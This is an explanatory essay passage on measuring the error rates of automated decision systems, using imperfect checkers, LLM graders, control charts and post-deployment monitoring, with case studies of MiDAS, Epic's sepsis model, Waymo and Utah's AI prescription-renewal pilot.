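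*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that upper limits on risk, already pessimistic, become more so when people combine several of them. Suppose an office checks 1,000 files for ten kinds of serious error and finds none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for each kind, and these add up to 3%. But applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives a limit of 0.3%.

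### When the checker misses errors

All these calculations assume that the checker is always right. If he finds only half the serious errors and never faults a sound decision, a system with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have a rate of 2%, the same as the professionals. A bigger sample would only make the office more confident in the wrong figure.

The formula that worked back from a reviewer's override rate to the system's error rate *e* applies here too. Now *c* is the share of serious errors that the checker catches, *w* is the share of sound decisions that he wrongly faults, and the rate he reports replaces the override rate:

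e = (reported rate − w) / (c − w)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In medical terms, *c* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *w* is its specificity. With *c* at 50% and *w* at zero, the correction turns a reported rate of 2% into 4%.

The office has to know *c* and *w*, and small mistakes about them matter. If it measures *c* with 50 seeded files and the checker finds 25 of the errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. The corrected error rate would then be from 3.1% to 5.5%, before allowing for chance in the main sample. Mistakes about *w* can distort the result even more, as they did with override rates.

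When *c* and *w* are close, the bottom of the fraction is small and the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. It can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI grader to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles.

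A checker's false alarms distort the results most when real errors are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used an automatic classifier to find similar pairs of points in different reviews of scientific papers. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in a test set (3.2%), so correcting for false matches reduced any raw rate below 3.2% to zero. A checker with the same false-alarm rate would be nearly useless for telling whether a system's error rate was 1% or 2%.

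The panel in the procedure removes most of this difficulty because it re-examines every decision the checker faults, which brings *w* close to zero. It helps less with *c*, which the office still has to estimate from seeded files or the panel's sample of agreed cases.

### Cervical smears

For decades, US laboratories have used spot checks that miss errors. Congress passed the law behind the current rules in 1988, after intensive press coverage of poor laboratories. The rules require a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that its screeners interpret as negative, unless one qualified supervisor does all the work. According to PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, laboratories do this before they release the reports. A woman whose slide is re-examined can therefore still get a corrected result.

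In CDC's example of how to calculate a false-negative rate, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more. The laboratory missed five of the 25 abnormal slides, so its false-negative rate is 20%, even though only 0.5% of its negative reports were wrong. Some researchers have published the percentage of negative reports that were wrong as if it were the false-negative rate, and others have rechecked only slides from women who later developed disease. This helps explain why the published rates cited in CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* range from less than 1% to 93%.

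Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the same example, a laboratory that reported every slide as negative without looking would be right 97.5% of the time. After federal inspectors found substantial deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory in 1993, the hospital had almost 30,000 slides reviewed, and the laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. That figure doesn't measure the share of abnormal slides the laboratory had missed.

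Rechecking a tenth of the negatives is also too little to identify a poor screener. Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides a year, of which 250 are abnormal. If she misses 20% of the abnormal slides, 50 end up among her negatives, and about five of them fall in the rechecked tenth. A screener who misses 10% would leave two or three there. Chance could easily hide that difference, even if the rechecker made no mistakes. Inspectors have the same problem when they assess whole laboratories. The federal surveys that CDC describes recheck at least 100 slides per laboratory, and a laboratory like the one in CDC's example would have no missed abnormalities among 100 random slides about 61% of the time.

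Recheckers can miss many errors. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial with 25,124 slides and found that routine rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it should have caught, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. It lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%. AutoPap, a computerised system, missed 34% in the same role. Human rescreeners may miss so many partly because the first screener has already removed the easy cases, and the low-prevalence effect makes the few that remain harder to spot.

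A rechecker that weak would expose only one or two of the 20% screener's 50 misses in a year, and none in about one year in four.

The same weakness makes laboratories look better than they are. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most US laboratories report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies find that they catch around 80%. The slides that recheckers miss account for most of the gap. If a laboratory finds 20 of 25 abnormal slides (80%) and the recheckers find 30% of the other five, it will calculate that it caught 20 out of 21.5, or 93%.

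CDC advises recheckers to work as they would in a normal screening, because an exhaustive search doesn't replicate routine practice. This is reasonable for comparing screeners' work, but the check then has the same weaknesses as the work it is checking, and the 73% shows how much that can matter.

Laboratories in Canada and Britain have used a better design, in which a quick look at each slide comes before the full screening instead of after it. At McGill University's hospital in Montreal, one screener spent 45 to 90 seconds on a slide and recorded a verdict, and another then screened it fully without knowing that verdict. Pathologists settled the cases that either screener had marked for review. The quick look was tested against the abnormal slides that the full screening caught. If it had found 60 out of 100 of them, for example, its catch rate would be 60%. For every six abnormal slides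 that only the quick look caught, the full screening would then have missed an estimated ten.

Across 51,792 smears, this method put the laboratory's catch rate at 85% in one period and 88% in the next, with individual screeners ranging from 64% to 100%. It still relies on the two screeners missing different slides. If some slides are hard for everyone, both screeners miss them and the estimated catch rate is too high. A benefits office could copy the design by having caseworkers quickly review a random set of files before the system decides them.

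*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* calls the 10% recheck worthwhile after a nine-month trial in which staff rechecked 3,097 of 31,914 slides and found seven errors in the original reports and two in the recheck itself. If the slides were a random tenth, the seven errors suggest about 72 in the whole workload, though chance alone allows a range of about 30 to 150. Seven women got a more accurate result, which is a real benefit, but a laboratory would need more than this to evaluate each screener. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control* (2008), a rapid review of every negative slide was enough to evaluate screeners, but the 10% review gave no significant results.

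Rechecking a slide also can't reveal cells that never reached it. CDC distinguishes laboratory errors from sampling errors, in which the doctor's instrument missed the abnormal area. Similarly, a benefits checker can't see a claimant's note about her lost job if it never made it into the file. To find such errors, the office would have to contact some of the claimants in its sample.

### Documents nobody read

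Lawyers use a similar check when they search for evidence. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software sorts the collection so that people don't have to read most of it. In an *elusion test*, reviewers take a random sample of the discarded documents and measure what share are relevant.

Suppose the software has found 10,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded ones and find six that are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.4%. This suggests that about 3,600 relevant documents were discarded, so the search found about 74% of the total. Allowing for chance, that share could be anywhere from 56% to 88%. If the software had found only 1,200 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean that it had found just 25% of the total. A low elusion rate therefore doesn't prove that a search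 was thorough, just as a low share of wrong negatives doesn't prove that a smear laboratory is good.

The classic demonstration is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). Lawyers preparing a case searched about 40,000 documents by computer, refining their requests until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, which was their target. Blair and Maron then sampled parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved, and had the lawyers judge those documents without knowing where they came from. From the results, Blair and Maron estimated that the searches had found, on average, about 20% of the relevant documents.

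The lawyers had good reason to be pleased, since nearly four-fifths of the retrieved documents were relevant. The relevant documents that were missed used other words. Someone searching for "accident" would not find a letter about an "unfortunate situation". Blair and Maron sampled only parts of the unretrieved collection, so the true share of relevant documents found may have been even lower. Search software has improved enormously since then, but people still can't judge what a search missed from its results.

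Human reviewers are also a poor standard of comparison. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used data from a research competition to compare software-assisted teams with people who read every document. The software-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average and the readers 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference in false alarms was clearer, as about 85% of the documents the software-assisted teams selected were relevant, compared with 32% for the readers.

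The result drew objections. Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the most successful teams, and the competition let teams appeal against judgements they disagreed with, but the readers could not. William Webber re-examined the data the same year and found that the readers varied widely and the best were about as reliable as the software-assisted teams, so the study doesn't show that software beats careful lawyers. It still gives a reason to distrust an elusion test that relies on one ordinary reader, who may overlook relevant documents in the sample just as he would in the full collection. In a 2014 exchange with two lawyers who favoured such sampling, Grossman and Cormack warned against relying too heavily on it, because the estimates can be very imprecise.

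### Making expert labels go further

Expert checkers are expensive, so researchers now often have an AI grader, usually a large language model, judge every case, and have people check the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. People label a calibration set to measure how often the grader catches errors and how often it raises false alarms. The formula uses these two rates to correct the number of errors the grader flags in all the other cases.

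*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels more directly. In the refined version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

people's rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in all files − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people check 500 random renewals and find 23 serious errors, or 4.6%. The grader flags 7% of those 500 files but 6% of all 10,000. The sample apparently contained a higher share of bad files than the full 10,000, so the estimate should come down. If λ is 1, the estimate falls by the full percentage point to 3.6%, and if λ is 0, the grader has no influence and the estimate stays at 4.6%. The method chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible, so a poor grader gets little weight.

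How much human labelling this saves depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match people's. Suppose a system has a 4% error rate, and the grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound decisions. An estimate from 500 human labels plus the grader would then be about as precise as one from 960 human labels alone. If the grader wrongly flagged 10% of sound decisions, the equivalent would be only about 600. In both cases, the office would still need people to label decisions.

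Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so if the checkers miss half of the errors, the corrected figure will leave them out too. The checkers should also label decisions without seeing the grader's verdict, but they don't always. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the grader's answer.

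The calibration cases must also resemble the cases to which the office applies the correction. An office can reuse Rogan–Gladen calibration for a different system only if the grader is equally accurate on both, and its accuracy could easily differ. For example, if a new version of the benefits software relies on stale payroll records and the grader does too, the grader will miss the errors this introduces. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using fresh labels from the decisions under study.

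Even good calibration leaves uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares language models' behaviour under two conditions. An automatic scorer put the difference at 11.3 percentage points, and correction reduced it to 3.2. Allowing for uncertainty about the scorer's accuracy gave a range of −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate. An office that reports only the corrected figure would hide that uncertainty.

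### How long the estimate lasts

If the office has drawn its sample properly and its checkers are good, it can state the serious error rate for the version of the system that ran in March, on that month's cases. A count of overrides or interventions can't provide that rate. To compare it with the professionals' rate, the office also needs the panel's verdicts on the caseworkers' decisions.

The error rate can change while the software stays the same. Suppose the system errs in 3% of simple renewals and 13% of hard ones, and one renewal in ten is hard, so the overall rate is 4%. If layoffs double the share of hard cases, the overall rate rises to 5%. An office that recorded results separately for simple and hard cases can recalculate the total for the new mix, as long as the error rate for each type stays the same. But if the vendor installs an update on 15 March, that month's decisions come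 from two different systems, and the office needs a separate sample for each.

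## Monitoring results after deployment

Post-deployment monitoring is meant to catch faults that appear between samples, for example a fault introduced by a software update in April, after the office has sampled March's renewals. It uses figures the office can collect continuously, such as how many payments the system stops and how many claimants complain.

Some laws now require monitoring, but the methods are immature. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* and describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system continues to work as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with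 it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law and how it affects society. None of these categories covers whether the system decides as well as the professionals it replaces. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and governing such systems, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic use.

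### Inputs and outputs

The earliest warning can come from the inputs, before the system has decided anything. Engineers call a change in the incoming cases *data drift*. *Concept drift* is when the cases look the same but the right answers change, perhaps because Parliament has lowered the income limit. Monitoring inputs can detect data drift within a day, but not concept drift.

It can also miss data drift that matters. Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category now (*p*) with the share in an earlier period (*q*):

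index = sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories

Suppose that the share of claimants with no payroll record doubles from 5% to 10%. The index is then about 0.04, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore anything below 0.1. Yet 500 more claimants a month now have no payroll record for the system to read. (The benefits office's figures are still invented.)

Stale records are harder to detect, because a payroll entry for a job that ended in March looks like one for a job that continues. The office could catch them by tracking how old the entries are, but somebody has to think of that in advance.

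Outputs are one step closer to harm. If the system normally stops 1,000 payments in 10,000 monthly renewals, chance will rarely change that total by more than 90 either way. A fault that wrongly stops another 200 payments should therefore show up within the month. But if a fault adds 100 wrongful stops and 100 wrongful renewals, the total stays at 1,000 while serious errors double from 200 to 400. The total can also change without a fault, for example when a factory closure leaves more people entitled to benefits. Technical measurements are even less informative. Nirujan and colleagues note that a model's decisions can get worse while its processor and memory use stay normal.

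### Complaints and control charts

Complaints come from people who believe the system has harmed them. They arrive only after the decision letter, and appeals can take months more. Leaving aside unfounded complaints, suppose 5% of people who receive a seriously wrong decision complain. At an error rate of 2%, the office makes 200 serious errors a month and can expect 10 complaints. If the rate rises to 4%, it can expect 20.

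The monthly number of complaints will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. A *control chart*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, helps to separate chance from real change. It plots each month's figure against limits calculated from a period when the process was stable. If complaints arrive independently, their monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For an average of 10, that is about 3.2. The traditional upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 20 complaints would trigger an alarm. This would almost never happen in a month when nothing had changed, but if the error rate doubled and complaints doubled with it, the chart would still miss the change in nearly half of months.

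An alarm set at 16 complaints a month would be useful, because it goes off in about 84% of months when the error rate doubles to 4% and in about 5% of normal months. But if only 1% of claimants who receive wrong decisions complain, the same doubling raises expected complaints from two to four a month. An alarm set at five then goes off in only about 37% of months with the 4% error rate, and still in about 5% of normal months.

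A false alarm every 20 months is tolerable on one chart, but an office with 20 such charts would get about one a month. It can reduce false alarms by using a *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over several months:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's complaints − k)

Here *k* is a reference value between the normal average and the raised average that the office wants to detect. Suppose the office wants to notice an increase from 10 complaints to 15. It sets *k* at 12 and investigates when the total reaches 10:

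| Month | Complaints | Complaints minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

No month reached 16 complaints, but the CUSUM alarm fired in month 7. With a steady average of 10 complaints a month, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 14 years. If the average rose to 15, the alarm would take about four months to fire. A fixed monthly limit would have to be set at 19 to give nearly as few false alarms, and it would take between five and six months to detect the same rise.

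The office cannot work out its error rate from either chart. Ten complaints a month could mean a 2% error rate with 5% of affected claimants complaining, or a 10% error rate with 1% complaining. Even a real change in the count is ambiguous, since a simpler complaint form could double complaints without any more errors. Complaints will also rarely reveal wrongful renewals.

Asking people for feedback doesn't fully solve this. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues, citing other research, say that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can.

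### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in October 2013 to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the original amount.

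Appeals gave an early warning of problems with the system's fraud findings. When people challenged them, lawyers discovered that the state could offer no supporting evidence, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The backlog of appeals, which included cases other than fraud, peaked at over 26,000 in April 2015. A state audit published in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them.

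Pressure for a wider review grew. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first review had found 93% of the findings it examined to be wrong, and that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, was calling for the state to review every automated case. The agency published its final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), almost four years after the system started:

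| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high in cases referred to investigators, but those cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't show that investigators reduced errors. Findings with human involvement were still unreliable, since the agency later reversed more than two in five of them.

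A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. A decision that accuses such a person of fraud and adds a large penalty is still a serious error.

An earlier agency statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had some involvement. In 72% of them, the fault was that the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits, averaging would make it look as if she had earned about $460 a week throughout, including the weeks when she said she had no work. The agency reversed these fraud findings unless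 the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another fault. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a data import problem that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

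A control chart with limits set from the system's first months would have shown the high error rate as normal, because the system was faulty from early on. The share of appeals that succeeded was a better warning, since it was alarming even without an earlier period for comparison. It still couldn't show the overall error rate, because few people appealed, even though the penalties were heavy. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so about 7% of the total went through an appeal.

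In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Incident reports

An incident report describes a single event that someone thought serious enough to write up, such as the agency stopping the income of a claimant on life support. It can reveal a rare, grave fault that would not show up in monthly totals, and one good report may justify switching the system off. The report may arrive within hours if the harm is obvious, or much later if staff first have to trace the harm to the software.

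Many incidents go unreported. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted were unsure where to report a model's behaviour and saw little incentive to do so. They also thought incident monitoring depended too much on what makes the news. Harm spread across thousands of people may not look like an incident in any single case, as when a claimant loses a small part of her payment and assumes the rules have changed. A year with no reports could therefore mean that the system is safe or that nobody is reporting problems.

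### Outcomes that nobody observes

Later outcomes are the most direct evidence of harm, but they may come too late to prevent it. If the office learns about overpayments from annual tax records, it may process another 120,000 renewals before it discovers a fault. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, costly or unavailable.

Some outcomes can't be observed because the decision itself prevents them, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, grants 600 and sees 30 borrowers default. The 5% default rate may look good, but the bank doesn't know how many of the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. Its records would be the same whether the number was 350 or 50.

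In the benefits office, selective labels could make a worse system look better. Tax records may show that a claimant whose payment continued was earning too much, but the office may never hear again from someone whose payment it wrongly stopped. If the system becomes harsher, the office will find fewer overpayments a year later, so its outcome figures will improve even though more people are losing money they need for rent.

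To fill the gap, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses. The benefits office could keep paying a random sample of the people whose payments the system would otherwise stop, while a panel investigates their cases.

A decision can also change the outcome that is supposed to test it. If the system wrongly stops a claimant's payment and she takes the first job she can find, the next payroll record will show an income and the decision will look right. Conversely, a correct hospital warning may look like a false alarm if it leads doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent serious illness.

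Epic, a US company that supplies many hospitals with patient-record software, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

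A hospital that monitored only the number of alerts could have seen a steady number without learning about those missed patients. Wong and colleagues could count them because they checked every patient's records for sepsis, whether or not the model had flagged the patient.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 it revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024, other researchers at the University of Michigan published another test of the original version. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Some of the model's apparent skill probably came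 from records of what doctors did when they already suspected sepsis.

### New versions and the missing comparison

Monitoring figures often mix several versions of a system. Suppose one version makes serious errors in 2% of cases for 11 months, and its replacement makes them in 6% of cases in December. The average for the year is 2.3%, which looks only slightly worse than the old rate, even though the version now in use makes serious errors three times as often. The office should record which version made each decision, and count each complaint in the month of the decision rather than the month it arrived. Recent months will then look better than they are until late complaints come in.

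Even separate charts for each version don't show how the software compares with professionals. The office could compare complaints before and after it introduced the software, but the cases may have changed, and people may be more willing to complain about a computer than about a caseworker. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners were still asking how to set baselines and how far performance can move from them before someone should act.

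### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that monitoring can do more. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, which over the distance driven means about 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

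Several things made this comparison possible. Injury crashes are visible regardless of how the car decided to drive, and US rules require companies to report them. Waymo's cars have driven far enough that chance explains very little of the difference in injury crashes. Public records also cover human drivers' crashes and mileage. Waymo used records from the counties where it operates, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

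Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction there was also 82%.

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Gizmodo notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company promotes, though Waymo replies that the papers passed peer review and the raw data is public. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also supports the main result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. That reduction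 ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small.

The institute could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because other robotaxi companies don't disclose their mileage. It also examined crash reports from several companies, but had to discard about a quarter of them and judge which of the rest a person would have reported. Its president said current data collection wasn't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets expand.

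The evidence is thinner for deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than the average human driver. This applies the rule of three to a rate of roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and it assumes that software updates never add defects. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, and Koopman expected the test to take about 20 years, but Waymo has since grown much faster. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles, neither of which was blamed on Waymo. With two fatal crashes, the same test would take about 630 million miles.

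Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver rather than a professional, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The company says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers would support a similar comparison across a wide range of crash types. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, describes an attempt by researchers in New York to compare Waymo with the city's for-hire vehicles. They reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times as high, based on only three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire crashes.

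The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. A City Journal opinion piece critical of the report explains that the for-hire figure counted only injuries that were life-threatening or likely to cause long-term disability, a much narrower category than the report used for all the city's vehicles. The report had found 0.71 injury crashes of any severity per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the for-hire fleet. This suggests that Waymo may be safer than professional drivers too, although its miles were driven in other cities. The current version of the report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but recommends a comparison with professional drivers before the city licenses robotaxis.

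Waymo's results also pool many versions of its software and include cars that sometimes request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. They therefore measure the whole service over several years, rather than the latest software working without help. The comparison is still useful for someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary car on the same streets.

Few professional decisions leave evidence this good. Nobody files a police report when a benefit is wrongly stopped, and no public record gives the number of serious errors caseworkers make per 10,000 renewals. A bank can count defaults only on the loans it grants. A hospital can check every patient's record for sepsis, but by then its staff may have acted on the software's warnings.

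## AI prescription renewals in Utah: the methods used in turn

Doctronic, an AI company, renews prescriptions in Utah under a three-stage plan for checking its decisions. Doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy in the first stage, every renewal afterwards in the second, and only a sample in the third. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the programme the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, but according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the agreement began in October 2025 and the first renewals in December.

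Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a company that wants to test a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity, photographs the label of her current medicine and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. The system also looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

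### The rules for each phase

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
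| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

In phase one, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions before they are final. In phase two, every decision is checked after it is final, and phase three uses spot checks instead. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a doctor at any stage.

*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026), citing Politico, describes the first phase differently. It reports that Doctronic was requiring physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the agreement counts patients, regardless of which drugs they take. Both accounts could be true if the company adopted a stricter rule than the state required.

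Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every decision. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, also reads the agreement as requiring a review of all 1,000 patients, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state can amend the plan in writing, so it may have relaxed the rule later, or the 10% may belong to phase three. If each patient makes one request, sampling 10% would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

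The agreement requires benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Without a pass mark set in advance, any rate of agreement between the doctors and the AI could count as consistent safety.

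### The results published in May

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one physician to 97%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

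Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physicians concluded | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second accepted | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither accepted | 22 |
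| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed in about 85% of all cases. This is lower than both figures for recommended renewals because so many escalations seemed unnecessary. An unnecessary escalation is usually the safer mistake, though a patient may run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

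*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says the review "looks very reasonable". It does look reasonable as a cautious start, but it would be a mistake to use the 97% as evidence that the AI can work without the physicians.

### Discrepant analysis

The 97% comes from a design called *discrepant analysis*, in which a second judge examines only the cases where the first judge and the system disagree. Statisticians criticised it in the 1990s, when researchers were using it to evaluate new tests for chlamydia. In Utah's version, the second physician could only raise the AI's score, because she could accept a renewal that the first physician had queried but never saw the renewals that he had wrongly approved.

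Invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 100 are unsound. The first physician queries half of the unsound ones, along with 40 of the 900 sound ones, and the second physician reads only what the first has queried:

| | Sound renewals | Unsound renewals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| First physician approved | 860 | 50 | 910 |
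| Second physician approved after a query | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Approved by either | 895 | 75 | 970 |
| Approved by neither | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The AI is right 90% of the time, but the published figure would be 97%. The second reading adds 60 approvals, 25 of them for unsound renewals, and does not correct the 50 unsound renewals that the first physician approved.

Now suppose the second physician reads all 1,000 and also queries 90. The first physician had queried 30 of these and approved the other 60, so at least one physician approves 970 and both approve 850. With the same AI and the same physicians, the score is 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if the rule requires two.

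An AI that never recommended an unsound renewal could also have scored 91% and then 97% if the first physician had queried 90 sound renewals and the second had upheld 30 of those queries. The May results are therefore compatible with an error rate of zero and with one of 10%.

The second opinion was useful because physicians differ in how much information they want before they sign, and it would be unfair to count every request for a blood test as a mistake by the AI. In Utah, the second physician accepted about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had queried. But physicians who differ that much would probably also disagree about some of the renewals the first physician approved, and no second physician reviewed those.

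The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The agreement doesn't require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the 91% too. Even with unbiased reviewers, the figure would measure how often they agreed with the AI, not how often the AI was correct.

### What the reviewers couldn't see

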